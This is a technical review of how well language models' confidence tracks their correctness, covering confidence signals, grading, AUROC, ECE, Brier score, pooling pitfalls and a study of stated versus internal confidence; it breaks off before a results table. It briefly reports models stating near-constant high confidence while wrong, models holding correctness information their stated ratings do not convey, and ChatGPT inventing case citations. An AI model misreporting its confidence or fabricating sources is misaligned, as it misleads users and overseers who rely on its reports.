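# How well a model's confidence tracks its correctness, across models, tasks and modalities

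## What it means for a model to be confident and correct

In AI research, confidence is a number that estimates how likely a model's answer is to be right. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, can produce several such numbers. It writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. It can also state a percentage when a prompt asks for one. Engineers want these numbers so that a system can abstain, or pass a case to a person, when its answer is probably wrong. Many studies find that the numbers only weakly separate right answers from wrong ones.

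*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its prompts with the question "Who was the third president of the United States?" If a model answers "Thomas Jefferson", researchers could measure its confidence in that answer in at least five ways. The values below are hypothetical.

| Confidence signal | Reading | How researchers get it | What they need | What it concerns |
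|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 90% | Ask the model for a number or a labelled class | Text output, one reply | This answer |
| Hedging confidence | 0.7 | Convert wording such as "It was probably Jefferson" into a number | Text output, one reply, a judge of the wording | This answer |
| Token-probability confidence | 0.80 | Read the probability the model gave to its answer | Token probabilities, one reply | This answer |
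| Sampling agreement | 0.7 | Ask ten times and count the replies that match | Text output, ten replies | Mainly the question |
| Probe | 0.75 | Run a small classifier on the model's activations | The model's internals and a set of graded answers | Either, depending on where the probe reads |

### How each reading works

Researchers ask models to state their confidence in quite different ways. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked for a guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0, either in a single reply or with the probability in a second turn. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer and offers ten labelled confidence classes, from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). For multiple-choice questions, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration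 in Large Language Models*, had models give a probability for every option. They rescaled the probabilities when these did not add up to 1.

To measure confidence expressed in hedges such as "probably", researchers have to convert the words into numbers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used a second language model to score how much uncertainty the wording conveyed. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) instead asked ten crowdworkers per language to mark the lowest and highest confidence that each phrase suggested. The researchers then fitted a probability distribution to those ranges. The English ranges were on average 0.23 wide, so a single value for a hedge leaves out a fair amount of disagreement and vagueness.

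Token-probability confidence is easiest to define when the model picks a lettered option. Terranova and colleagues take the probabilities of the letters A to D at the point where the answer goes, divide each by their sum, and keep the largest. If "B" for Jefferson has 0.72 and the other three letters share 0.18, the confidence is 0.72 / 0.90, or 0.80. (The missing 0.10 went to tokens that are not option letters.)

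Confidence is harder to define for free-form answers, which can span several tokens. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 has a sequence probability of about 0.65, the product of the three, and each further token lowers it. Many researchers therefore use the geometric mean, 0.87 in this case, which does not shrink just because an answer is long. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists several quantities that earlier work has used for token confidence: single-token probability, sequence likelihood, length-normalised likelihood and inverse perplexity (perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under the model). So two papers that report "token confidence" may be reporting different quantities.

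These calculations may also measure how predictable the wording is rather than whether the claim is true. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word follows naturally from the ones before it but the claim is false. One way around this is a method Kadavath and colleagues call P(True). They show the model its proposed answer, ask whether it is (A) true or (B) false, and read the probability of "(A)". That probability applies to a judgement about the claim, though the model still has to make the judgement. Both approaches require token probabilities, which the companies behind the leading commercial models often withhold.

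Sampling avoids that obstacle but requires more computation. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) estimates about ten times more. Suppose that seven of ten replies to the same question name Jefferson, two name John Adams and one names James Monroe. Agreement with "Jefferson" is then 0.7. When answers are free-form, the method must also determine which replies mean the same thing. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) describes semantic entropy, which uses an auxiliary model to group replies that imply one another. It then computes the entropy of the groups, minus the sum of p log p, where p is a group's probability. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.80, and ten equivalent replies would give 0.

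Suppose the user saw only the reply "James Monroe". The semantic entropy is still 0.80, because it measures the spread of all ten replies and so describes the question rather than any single reply. Tao and colleagues left multi-sample methods out of their comparison partly for that reason, and *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) draws the same distinction for computer programs. Sampling agreement is a borderline case. Xiong and colleagues compute it as the share of samples that match a given answer, so Monroe gets 0.1 and Jefferson 0.7. But two replies that answer "Jefferson" get the same score even if one reasons soundly and the other gets there by a lucky mistake.

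A probe can estimate whether a particular answer is correct or whether the model can answer the question at all. Santilli and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the activations (the internal numbers a model computes to produce its output) at the last token of the answer, so their probe concerns that answer. Kadavath and colleagues trained a classifier to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know", at the end of the question, before any answer exists. They drew 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training data held 20 copies of the question with the label "know" and 10 with "don't know". Strictly, this is more than a probe, since they retrained the whole model along with the classifier. Both methods learn from graded answers, so the grader's mistakes carry over into their scores.

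### Deciding whether the answer is right

A script can grade multiple-choice answers by comparing letters, which leaves little room for dispute, but researchers still make choices that affect the result. Michael and colleagues count the option with the highest stated probability as the model's answer and give proportional credit for ties. Tao and colleagues discard replies that do not follow the requested format. Exclusions can be large. Michael and colleagues started with 230 logic questions from the American law school admission test and had 86 after cleaning. If the excluded items are harder than the rest, which is plausible but not certain, the model will look better than it would on the full set.

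Free-form answers need a looser rule, because an exact string comparison treats "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" as different answers. An older method counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer and marks it correct if the overlap passes a threshold. Tian and colleagues instead asked GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to judge whether the two answers were equivalent. On one set of trivia questions they had to use GPT-4, because GPT-3.5 disagreed too often with a human evaluator.

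Santilli and colleagues compared seven scoring methods with human ratings of 450 answers, each rated four times. Judge models agreed with people best. Most of the methods that earlier studies relied on, which measure word overlap or similarity between numerical representations of the texts, did poorly, and some depended heavily on the threshold. This is a good reason to prefer judge models, but *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) points out that their labels involve chance, which most earlier work ignores. It adds that a researcher could improve a favoured method's ranking by choosing the scoring rule.

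A long answer can be partly correct, which makes it hard to grade as simply right or wrong. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that there may be no clear answer to whether a paragraph about Jefferson is correct if nine of its ten claims are true. It cites work that uses FActScore, which measures the share of a text's factual claims that a reference source supports. To compare confidence with a share, researchers must pick a cut-off, use a statistic that accepts fractions, or attach a separate confidence to each claim. Tian and colleagues suggested something close to the last option, breaking a long text into a series of short questions.

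Grading errors matter because they put right answers in the pile of wrong ones, and the reverse. Santilli and colleagues worked out the effect on AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one (0.5 means no information). Let A be the true AUROC, t the share of answers marked right that really are right, and n the share marked wrong that really are wrong. If the errors have nothing to do with confidence, their expression simplifies to:

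measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(t + n − 1)

If the true AUROC is 0.80 and the grader's t and n are both 0.9, the measured AUROC would be 0.74. If t and n are both 0.8, it would be 0.68. When a study finds a weak link between confidence and correctness, grader errors may therefore be part of the reason.

Grading errors that depend on confidence are worse than those that don't, because they can push the result either way. The best-documented cause is answer length. Long answers have low sequence probability and tend to score badly on word overlap even when they are right, which makes sequence probability look better at detecting errors than it is. Santilli and colleagues found that length alone, used as a confidence signal, competed well with real methods under word-overlap scoring but ranked last under judge models. They also warn against using the same model as both the judge and the source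 of the confidence signal. Tian and colleagues partly did this by using GPT-3.5 to grade its own answers to science questions. GPT-3.5 was given the reference answers, which limits the problem, but the overlap could still affect their results.

### Early findings

Work from 2005 found that neural networks were well calibrated on two-way classification, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed that this no longer held for the larger, more accurate networks of its day, which tended to be overconfident. On a set of small colour images in 100 categories, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.9 percentage points for an old five-layer network and 16.5 for a 110-layer one. Dividing the larger network's raw scores by a single constant fitted on held-out images,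 a method the paper calls temperature scaling, cut its gap to 1.3 points without changing any of its predictions.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know", by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, studied models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and calibration improved with size. However, replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration. The P(IK) classifier, when trained only on trivia, reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on completing passages from stories. The models also looked badly calibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, but a temperature adjustment largely corrected this.

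By 2023 the models in wide use had all had that training, and many came without token probabilities. Two groups asked models to state their confidence as a number. Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than what they called the model's conditional probabilities, often halving the calibration error. For GPT-4 on trivia, the error fell from 0.078 to 0.024. However, they estimated those probabilities from ten samples, so they were really comparing stated confidence with agreement among samples.

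Xiong and colleagues got less encouraging results. Across five models and eight datasets, stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. GPT-4, the best of the five, had an average AUROC of 0.627. On school mathematics problems, when prompted to reason step by step, it stated 100% confidence every time and was right 93.6% of the time. Its calibration error was only 0.064, but because every answer had the same stated confidence, the numbers couldn't help identify the wrong ones. When the group sampled five replies from GPT-3.5 and used their agreement as the measure of confidence, AUROC on those problems rose from 0.55 to 0.93.

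These models are now several generations old, and the two studies differ in their questions, prompts and statistics as well as their conclusions. Neither result should be assumed to hold for a current system without further evidence. People still have to decide how much to rely on a model's confidence. Guo and colleagues describe a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle detector has low confidence, and a diagnostic system that should pass uncertain cases to a doctor. If confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones, the doctor receives many cases the system got right and never sees many it got wrong. People reading a chatbot's answers face the same problem with less protection. Tao and colleagues give the example of a New York lawyer who filed case citations that ChatGPT had made up.

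If one model's confidence is only weakly linked to its correctness on one set of questions, will the link also be weak for other models, other tasks, and inputs such as images or sound? What kind of study could show that it is?

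## How the link between confidence and correctness is measured

Researchers mostly use four statistics to measure how closely a model's confidence tracks its correctness. The point-biserial correlation and AUROC measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration, which is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. The Brier score reflects both. A model can do well on one statistic and badly on another, so readers can learn little from a finding that confidence is "only weakly linked" to correctness unless they know which statistic was used.

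All four need only a confidence score and a right-or-wrong label for each answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) say in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that most current benchmarks can supply both. But they found no calibration results in developers' technical reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers, who don't all use the same statistic.

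### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 70 answers a confidence of 0.9 and gets 60 of them right. It gives the other 30 a confidence of 0.7 and gets 20 right. Its accuracy, which the formulas below call p, is 0.80, and its mean confidence is 0.84.

The point-biserial correlation is the ordinary Pearson correlation between confidence and correctness, with correctness scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It runs from −1 to 1. Because correctness takes only two values, the formula reduces to:

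r = (mean confidence when right − mean confidence when wrong) ÷ SD(confidence) × √(p(1 − p))

SD is the standard deviation. In the example, mean confidence is 0.85 for the 80 right answers and 0.80 for the 20 wrong ones, a difference of 0.05. The SD of confidence is 0.092, and √(0.8 × 0.2) is 0.4. So r is (0.05 ÷ 0.092) × 0.4, or about 0.22.

AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one, which makes 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 600 pairs and the lower confidence in 200. The remaining 800 pairs tie, and each tie counts as half:

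AUROC = (pairs where the right answer is higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs = (600 + 400) ÷ 1,600 = 0.625

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's formula for AUROC has no term for ties, whereas standard software counts each tie as half. Taken literally, the formula would give 600 ÷ 1,600, or 0.375, as if confidence tended to be higher on wrong answers than on right ones.

To compute ECE, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. They then take the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

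ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

The 70 answers at 0.9 have an accuracy of 0.857, a gap of 0.043. The 30 answers at 0.7 have an accuracy of 0.667, a gap of 0.033. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, is 0.04, which is the ECE. Since ECE ignores the sign of each gap, Michael and colleagues also report overconfidence, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. Here it is also 0.04 (0.84 − 0.80), because the model is overconfident in both bins. If it were overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, the gaps would partly cancel in the overconfidence figure but not in ECE.

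The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness:

Brier = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (confidence − correctness)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. In an example with 100 answers, each given a confidence of 0.9 or 0.7, a right answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.7, a right answer adds 0.09 and a wrong one adds 0.49. The sum is 15.4, so the model's score is 0.154. The model's overall accuracy, p, is 0.80. If it had given every answer a confidence of 0.80, it would have scored p(1 − p), or 0.160, so its actual score is less than 4% lower.

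The Brier score equals the constant forecast's score, 0.160 here, plus a penalty for miscalibration and minus a credit for separating answers by how likely they are to be correct. The penalty is the weighted average of the squared gaps between accuracy and confidence, which is 0.0016 here. The credit is the weighted average of the squared differences between each bin's accuracy and overall accuracy, which is 0.0076. The Brier score alone doesn't show how much each part contributes. It also depends heavily on accuracy. For a model that is right 95% of the time, a seemingly excellent score of 0.05 is worse than the 0.0475 it would get by always stating a confidence of 0.95.

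Two variations on the example show more clearly what each statistic measures. In the first, the model gives every answer a confidence of 0.80. In the second, the two groups of answers stay the same but each confidence is 0.4 lower, so 0.9 becomes 0.5 and 0.7 becomes 0.3.

| Statistic | What it measures | Example | Always 0.80 | 0.4 taken off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-biserial correlation | Discrimination | 0.22 | Undefined | 0.22 |
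| AUROC | Discrimination | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| ECE | Calibration | 0.04 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Brier score | Both | 0.154 | 0.160 | 0.282 |

The original example therefore has good calibration but weak discrimination. Suppose a company sends the 30 low-confidence answers to a human reviewer. The reviewer catches 10 of the 20 errors and also has to read 20 correct answers. Choosing 30 answers at random would have caught six errors on average, so using the confidence scores helps, but the other 10 errors still reach users with a confidence of 0.9.

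### Which property matters

The constant forecast in the table is perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out errors. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a degenerate case and therefore reports both ECE and AUROC. A similar case occurs in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026), where Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite chose one of five confidence levels for each of its answers. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from scores to probabilities on a separate set of graded answers, reduced the ECE from 0.25 to 0.009, making the scores almost perfectly calibrated. But the AUROC, averaged over four sets of questions, was only 0.52, so the scores were nearly useless for identifying wrong answers. Platt scaling does not fix this because it does not improve the ranking.

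Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it ignores whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, takes AUROC as the main metric because it measures whether a system could use confidence to decide when to defer to a person. The choice depends largely on how the confidence will be used. Someone who reads "90%" and acts on it needs the number to be accurate, while a system that passes its least certain tenth of cases to a doctor needs only the ranking. Another argument for AUROC is that developers can often repair calibration afterwards using some graded answers, as Guo and colleagues did with temperature scaling, but rescaling the scores without changing their order cannot improve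 discrimination.

ECE has weaknesses even as a measure of calibration. Its value changes with the choice of bins, which papers rarely justify. Michael and colleagues, for example, added an eleventh bin for answers with a confidence of exactly 1, to keep them separate from answers at 0.95. ECE also tends to be too high in small samples, because gaps due to chance don't cancel between bins. If a bin holds ten answers at 0.8 confidence and each has an 80% chance of being right, the expected gap between confidence and accuracy is still about 0.10.

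### How spread limits the correlation

Even a perfectly calibrated signal has a low correlation with correctness if the confidence values lie close together. Under perfect calibration, average correctness at each confidence level is just the confidence itself, so the covariance between confidence and correctness equals the variance of confidence. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

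r = SD(confidence)² ÷ (SD(confidence) × √(p(1 − p))) = SD(confidence) ÷ √(p(1 − p))

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence correlates only weakly with its correctness. If a perfectly calibrated model has an accuracy of 0.8 and its confidence has an SD of 0.05, then r is 0.05 divided by the SD of correctness, 0.4, which gives 0.125. For example, a model might give half its answers a confidence of 0.85 and get 85% of them right, and give the other half 0.75 and get 75% right. Its ECE would be zero and its AUROC about 0.58.

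Medical statisticians know this relationship in a slightly different form. In So and Sham's framework for predicted disease risks (*A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants*, 2010), the variance of the risks divided by p(1 − p), where p is now the share of people with the disease, equals the difference in mean predicted risk between people with and without the disease. For the model above, that difference is 0.0025 ÷ 0.16, so the mean confidence of its right answers is only about 1.6 percentage points higher than that of its wrong ones. The spread of scores also affects AUROC. *Risk prediction for individual patients* reports an AUROC of 0.67 for normally distributed risk scores and 0.83 for uniformly distributed ones. The second figure matches the algebraic result for perfectly calibrated scores spread evenly from 0 to 1.

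Spread can be low for two reasons. The questions may all be about equally hard for the model, leaving little difference for confidence to track, or they may vary a lot in difficulty without the confidence signal reflecting it. The formula gives the same correlation in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers need a better signal on the same questions, such as one of the internal signals from the previous section.

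The formula limits the correlation, r, only for calibrated signals. If a model assigned a confidence of 0.81 to every right answer and 0.79 to every wrong one, its confidence would barely vary, but r would be 1. For any signal, r is the calibrated value multiplied by the slope of a line fitted to correctness against confidence. The slope is 1 under perfect calibration, 0 if confidence has no linear relation to correctness, and negative if higher confidence goes with more errors.

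Comparing a model's observed correlation with that of a calibrated signal with the same spread shows whether low spread explains a weak result. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers and asked them to match each to its writer, aged 17, 28 or 45, with a confidence for each match. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence had an SD of 7 percentage points and a correlation with correctness of 0.12. Its accuracy across the prompts was about 87%, so a calibrated signal with the same spread would have had a correlation of 0.21. Low spread therefore explains much of the weakness, but not all. For the older GPT-4o, the calibrated correlation would be 0.17, but the observed correlation was −0.27, and low spread can't explain the negative sign.

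A model with nearly constant confidence can still show a strong correlation, as the 0.81 and 0.79 example shows, so Lee overstates the case in writing that it cannot "by construction". The claim does hold for calibrated signals and is a fair guide to most real ones. A bigger concern is that the study used only three texts. If GPT-4o happened to be most confident about the text it most often got wrong, that alone could make its correlation negative.

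### How accuracy affects the comparison

The correlation also changes with accuracy, even when confidence separates right from wrong answers equally well. In the worked example, 75% of right answers and 50% of wrong answers had a confidence of 0.9. If those two percentages stay fixed while accuracy changes, AUROC stays at 0.625, but the correlation is 0.26 at 50% accuracy, 0.22 at 80% and 0.08 at 98%. This effect alone may explain why a study finds a lower correlation on easy questions than on hard ones.

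Psychologists had similar problems measuring how well people judge their own answers. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, recommend against simple correlations because they mix a person's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with a general tendency to report high or low confidence, such as, in an extreme case, answering "low confidence" every time out of modesty. In theory, this tendency doesn't affect AUROC if the confidence scale has enough levels. But when a model reports 95% confidence for most of its answers, AUROC cannot recover the differences in confidence that those identical scores hide.

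AUROC still depends on how well people perform the task. Fleming and Lau give the case of a person guessing at random between two options. Half the guesses are right by luck, so no one could tell them from the wrong ones. People therefore tend to get a higher AUROC on easier tasks even if their self-knowledge is the same. The example above assumed a fixed AUROC to isolate the arithmetic of the correlation, but on real tasks AUROC may change with performance.

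Fleming and Lau prefer an alternative measure called meta-d′. It estimates how much evidence a person would need to produce the observed confidence ratings if they used that evidence perfectly. Dividing meta-d′ by d′, the evidence apparent in the answers themselves, gives an efficiency. An efficiency of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the decision was lost when the person rated their confidence. The method assumes particular bell-shaped distributions of evidence, usually for a choice between two options. That assumption is reasonable for someone judging which of two patches is brighter, but I would not apply it to a chatbot writing free-form answers without checking it first.

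### Correlations within models, between models and over pooled answers

Suppose model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 and is right on 90 of 100. Model B gives every answer 0.75 and is right on 50 of 100. Neither model's confidence contains any information about which of its own answers are right, and each has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. But if a researcher puts all 200 answers into one file, the correlation between confidence and correctness is about 0.44:

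- Overall accuracy is 0.70 and the SD of confidence is 0.10.
- Mean confidence is 0.879 for right answers and 0.783 for wrong ones, a difference of 0.095 before rounding.
- r = 0.095 ÷ 0.10 × √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.44.

The pooled AUROC is 0.74. Of the 8,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, 5,000 compare answers from different models, and in 90% of those the right answer comes from model A, which is more confident. The other 3,400 pairs compare two answers from the same model, and both answers always have equal confidence. The pooled AUROC is therefore above 0.5 only because confidence shows which model gave the answer.

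The three correlations in this example measure different things. A correlation over items within one model measures how well its confidence indicates which of its answers to trust, which is what a user of a single chatbot wants to know. A correlation over models, computed from each model's mean confidence and accuracy, measures whether more confident models are more accurate. It equals 1 in this example, as it always does when there are only two models and the more confident one is more accurate. The pooled correlation is rarely useful, because it mixes the other two in proportions that depend on how many answers each model contributed and how much the models differ.

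The three correlations differ widely for Lee's six models. Within individual models, they ranged from −0.27 to +0.12. Across the six models, the published mean confidences and accuracies imply a correlation of about −0.5, since some of the least accurate models stated the highest confidence, but six models are far too few to estimate this precisely. Pooling all the answers would give about −0.3, mostly because of differences between models. The pooled figure has the wrong sign for Claude Fable 5, whose own correlation was positive.

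This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which an association across a whole population runs in the opposite direction within its subgroups. In *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) argue that the paradox is more common than researchers assume, and most likely when researchers use data about one level, such as populations, to draw conclusions about another, such as individuals. AI studies are particularly prone to it because they often combine many models and benchmarks to get a large sample.

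Pooling over tasks causes the same problem. Ghinassi and colleagues used four sets of questions, with accuracies from roughly 40% to over 80%. They compared a signal based on how much repeated answers differ with one of their own, which measures how closely the model's reasoning relates to the images and sounds in the question. On the combined set, the first signal had the higher AUROC, 0.637 against 0.612. When they computed AUROC separately for each set and averaged the four results, the second was higher, 0.610 against 0.602. Both gaps are small, but the first signal's lead on the combined set came largely from giving higher values to the easier sets.

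Pooling can have the opposite effect on ECE, making calibration look better than it is in any of the groups. If two models always give a confidence of 0.75, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, each has an ECE of 0.15. If both give the same number of answers, their pooled ECE is zero.

The simplest remedy is to compute each statistic separately for every model and task before averaging. *Repeated Measures Correlation* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2017) describes another method, which estimates one slope shared by all individuals and removes the differences between their averages. Applied to models, this method would assume that they share a slope, but Lee's mix of positive and negative correlations suggests that they may not. A multilevel analysis can let the slope vary.

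### When errors are few

AUROC depends on the number of wrong answers as well as the total. With 99 right answers and one wrong one, it is simply the share of right answers that have higher confidence than that single error, with ties counting half. Another error might have landed anywhere. If confidence carries no information and there are no ties, the standard deviation of AUROC over repeated samples is:

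√((right + wrong + 1) ÷ (12 × right × wrong))

When confidence is unrelated to correctness, the standard deviation of AUROC over 100 answers is 0.06 with 50 errors, 0.07 with 20, 0.13 with 5 and 0.29 with one. An AUROC of 0.75 from five errors is therefore less than two standard deviations from chance. With no errors, AUROC is undefined because there are no pairs of correct and incorrect answers to compare. Having too few errors becomes a bigger problem as models improve, because a model that is right 98% of the time makes only 20 errors on a benchmark of 1,000 questions.

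Ferdous's study tested the small model Qwen2-VL-2B on about 100 food photographs under each of 19 conditions, most of them with degraded images. Under the heaviest image compression, accuracy was 95% and the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.88. The AUROC's 95% confidence interval ran from 0.50 to 1.00, so the data were compatible with anything from no discrimination to perfect discrimination between correct and incorrect answers.

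The narrow intervals are more suspect than the wide one. On clean photographs the model was 99% accurate, so it made about one error. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.49 (interval 0.47 to 0.51), and token-probability confidence had 0.92 (0.86 to 0.97). Ferdous calls the difference statistically robust because the intervals do not overlap, but these are bootstrap intervals, computed by repeatedly resampling the observed answers. With only one error, every usable sample contains copies of that error and no others. The intervals therefore reflect how precisely the study ranked that error among the correct answers, and don't indicate where another error would rank. The comparison on heavily downscaled images is better evidence because it includes about eight errors. There, the AUROC was 0.50 for stated confidence and 0.95 for token-probability confidence.

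### Ties and near-constant confidence

Models often repeat a handful of confidence values, which affects each statistic differently. If every answer has the same confidence, the correlation is undefined because its formula divides by a standard deviation of zero, while AUROC is exactly 0.5 because all pairs tie. In one of Ferdous's conditions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 with an interval from 0.50 to 0.50. Constant confidence would produce the same result, so the narrow interval doesn't show that the estimate is precise.

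The correlation becomes erratic when nearly all confidence values are the same. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and 99 have a confidence of 0.9 while one has 0.5. If the answer at 0.5 is wrong, r is 0.20, almost as high as in the worked example. If it is right, r is −0.05. AUROC barely changes, from 0.525 to 0.494. A correlation of 0.20 can therefore reflect a modest tendency across many answers or one low-confidence answer that happened to be wrong, and readers cannot tell which from the coefficient alone.

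When a model's confidence is constant, ECE is the distance between that constant and the model's accuracy. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) warns that ECE can look deceptively low when confidence has collapsed to a narrow range near average accuracy. In Ferdous's results, mean stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, so ECE changed mostly with accuracy. In the darkest images, accuracy fell to 22% and ECE rose to 0.65, which is 0.87 minus 0.22. For a constant confidence k and accuracy p, the Brier score is p(1 − p) + (k − p)², so it too changes only with accuracy and the distance between accuracy and k.

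Ties in confidence also matter for selective answering, where a system rejects its least confident answers and researchers measure accuracy on the rest. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B classify the sentiment of film reviews. The model used only eight confidence values, and more than half of its answers had 95% confidence. The system could reach 97.9% accuracy by rejecting 23.6% of the answers, but it had to reject 39.7% to reach at least 98%, because there was no threshold in between.

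A common summary of this trade-off is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy against the share of answers rejected. By convention, the curve ends at an accuracy of 1 when the system rejects everything. The area depends on how researchers join the points. In the worked example, accuracy is 0.80 with nothing rejected and 0.857 after the 30 answers with confidence 0.7 are rejected. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.90. Using steps, which hold accuracy constant until the next available threshold, gives 0.84. Most of the difference comes from the last segment, where the straight line rises from 0.857 to 1 even though the 70 remaining answers can't be ranked by confidence.

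The choice between straight lines and steps can change which method ranks first. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five confidence signals on four classification datasets. Agreement among four sampled answers ranked first with straight lines, at 0.808, and last with steps, at 0.683. Token-probability confidence, which has few ties, scored 0.723 with both. The researchers recommend steps, which is clearly right for the final stretch of the curve. The case is less clear elsewhere, because a system could break ties at random and reject part of a tied group, which would bring its accuracy close to the straight line.

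## Stated confidence and internal confidence in the same model

When a model's stated confidence barely separates its right answers from its wrong ones, the model may have no information about which answers are right, or it may have that information and fail to report it. Researchers can tell these apart by checking an internal signal on the same questions. They can also test whether the model acts on the information, for example by declining to answer when it is probably wrong. Having the information, reporting it and acting on it are separate abilities, so a model could withhold most of its wrong answers and still state 95% confidence every time.

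### Answering first and deciding later

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) adapts a design from animal research, in which a rodent judged which odour dominated a mixture, then chose whether to wait for a reward or leave and start a new trial. In phase 1 of the language-model version, the model answers a question. It then sees the question and its answer in a separate prompt and rates how likely the answer is to be correct. In phase 2, it sees the question and answer again in another prompt and chooses whether to give the answer to a fictitious user or abstain. The phase 1 prompts don't mention abstention, and the phase 2 prompt doesn't include the confidence rating.

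Kumaran tested Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B on two benchmarks, without letting them reason before answering. One was a four-option version of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The other was a science and mathematics subset of MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. The models stated their confidence both as one of ten labelled classes and as a whole number from 0 to 100. Token-probability confidence was the probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on separate questions.

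Token-probability confidence had an AUROC for correctness of 0.62 to 0.80 across the eight combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for class-based stated confidence and 0.50 to 0.68 for numeric stated confidence. Token probabilities had the highest AUROC in all eight. They also had a much lower ECE, but that comparison is unfair because Kumaran calibrated them on graded answers and did not calibrate stated confidence.

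In Kumaran's regression predicting correctness from all three signals, token probabilities alone accounted for 42% to 87% of the explained variation, while the stated signals typically added about 2% of their own. So these models had some information about correctness that their ratings didn't convey, though not much, since an AUROC of 0.62 isn't far above chance.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's scaled probabilities on SimpleQA, while Kumaran reports 0.74 at the same temperature and accuracy. The two probably calculate AUROC differently, perhaps with one scoring all four options and the other only the chosen one.

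Kumaran also tested four models that reason before answering (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B with reasoning switched on) and added two harder benchmarks for them, SuperGPQA-hard and the free-form Humanity's Last Exam. Token probabilities no longer had an advantage, and stated confidence had the higher AUROC in four of the seven combinations where both signals were available.

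This is partly a measurement problem. By the time a reasoning model writes its answer, its reasoning has usually settled on one, so the answer's probability is close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. Kumaran tried to avoid this on two benchmarks by cutting the reasoning off at 95% of its length and reading the option probabilities there, but they were already close to 0 or 1. The clear advantage of token probabilities therefore applies to models that answer directly, and it may not hold for all of those. Tao and colleagues compared 80 models and found a different ranking of the signals, although Ferdous's results for a small vision model match Kumaran's ranking.

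### The decision-truth gap

Kumaran then measured how well each signal predicted the phase 2 decision. Here AUROC compares answers the model committed to with answers it withheld. The decision-truth gap is the difference between the two AUROCs:

gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

The results on SimpleQA, using class-based stated confidence, were:

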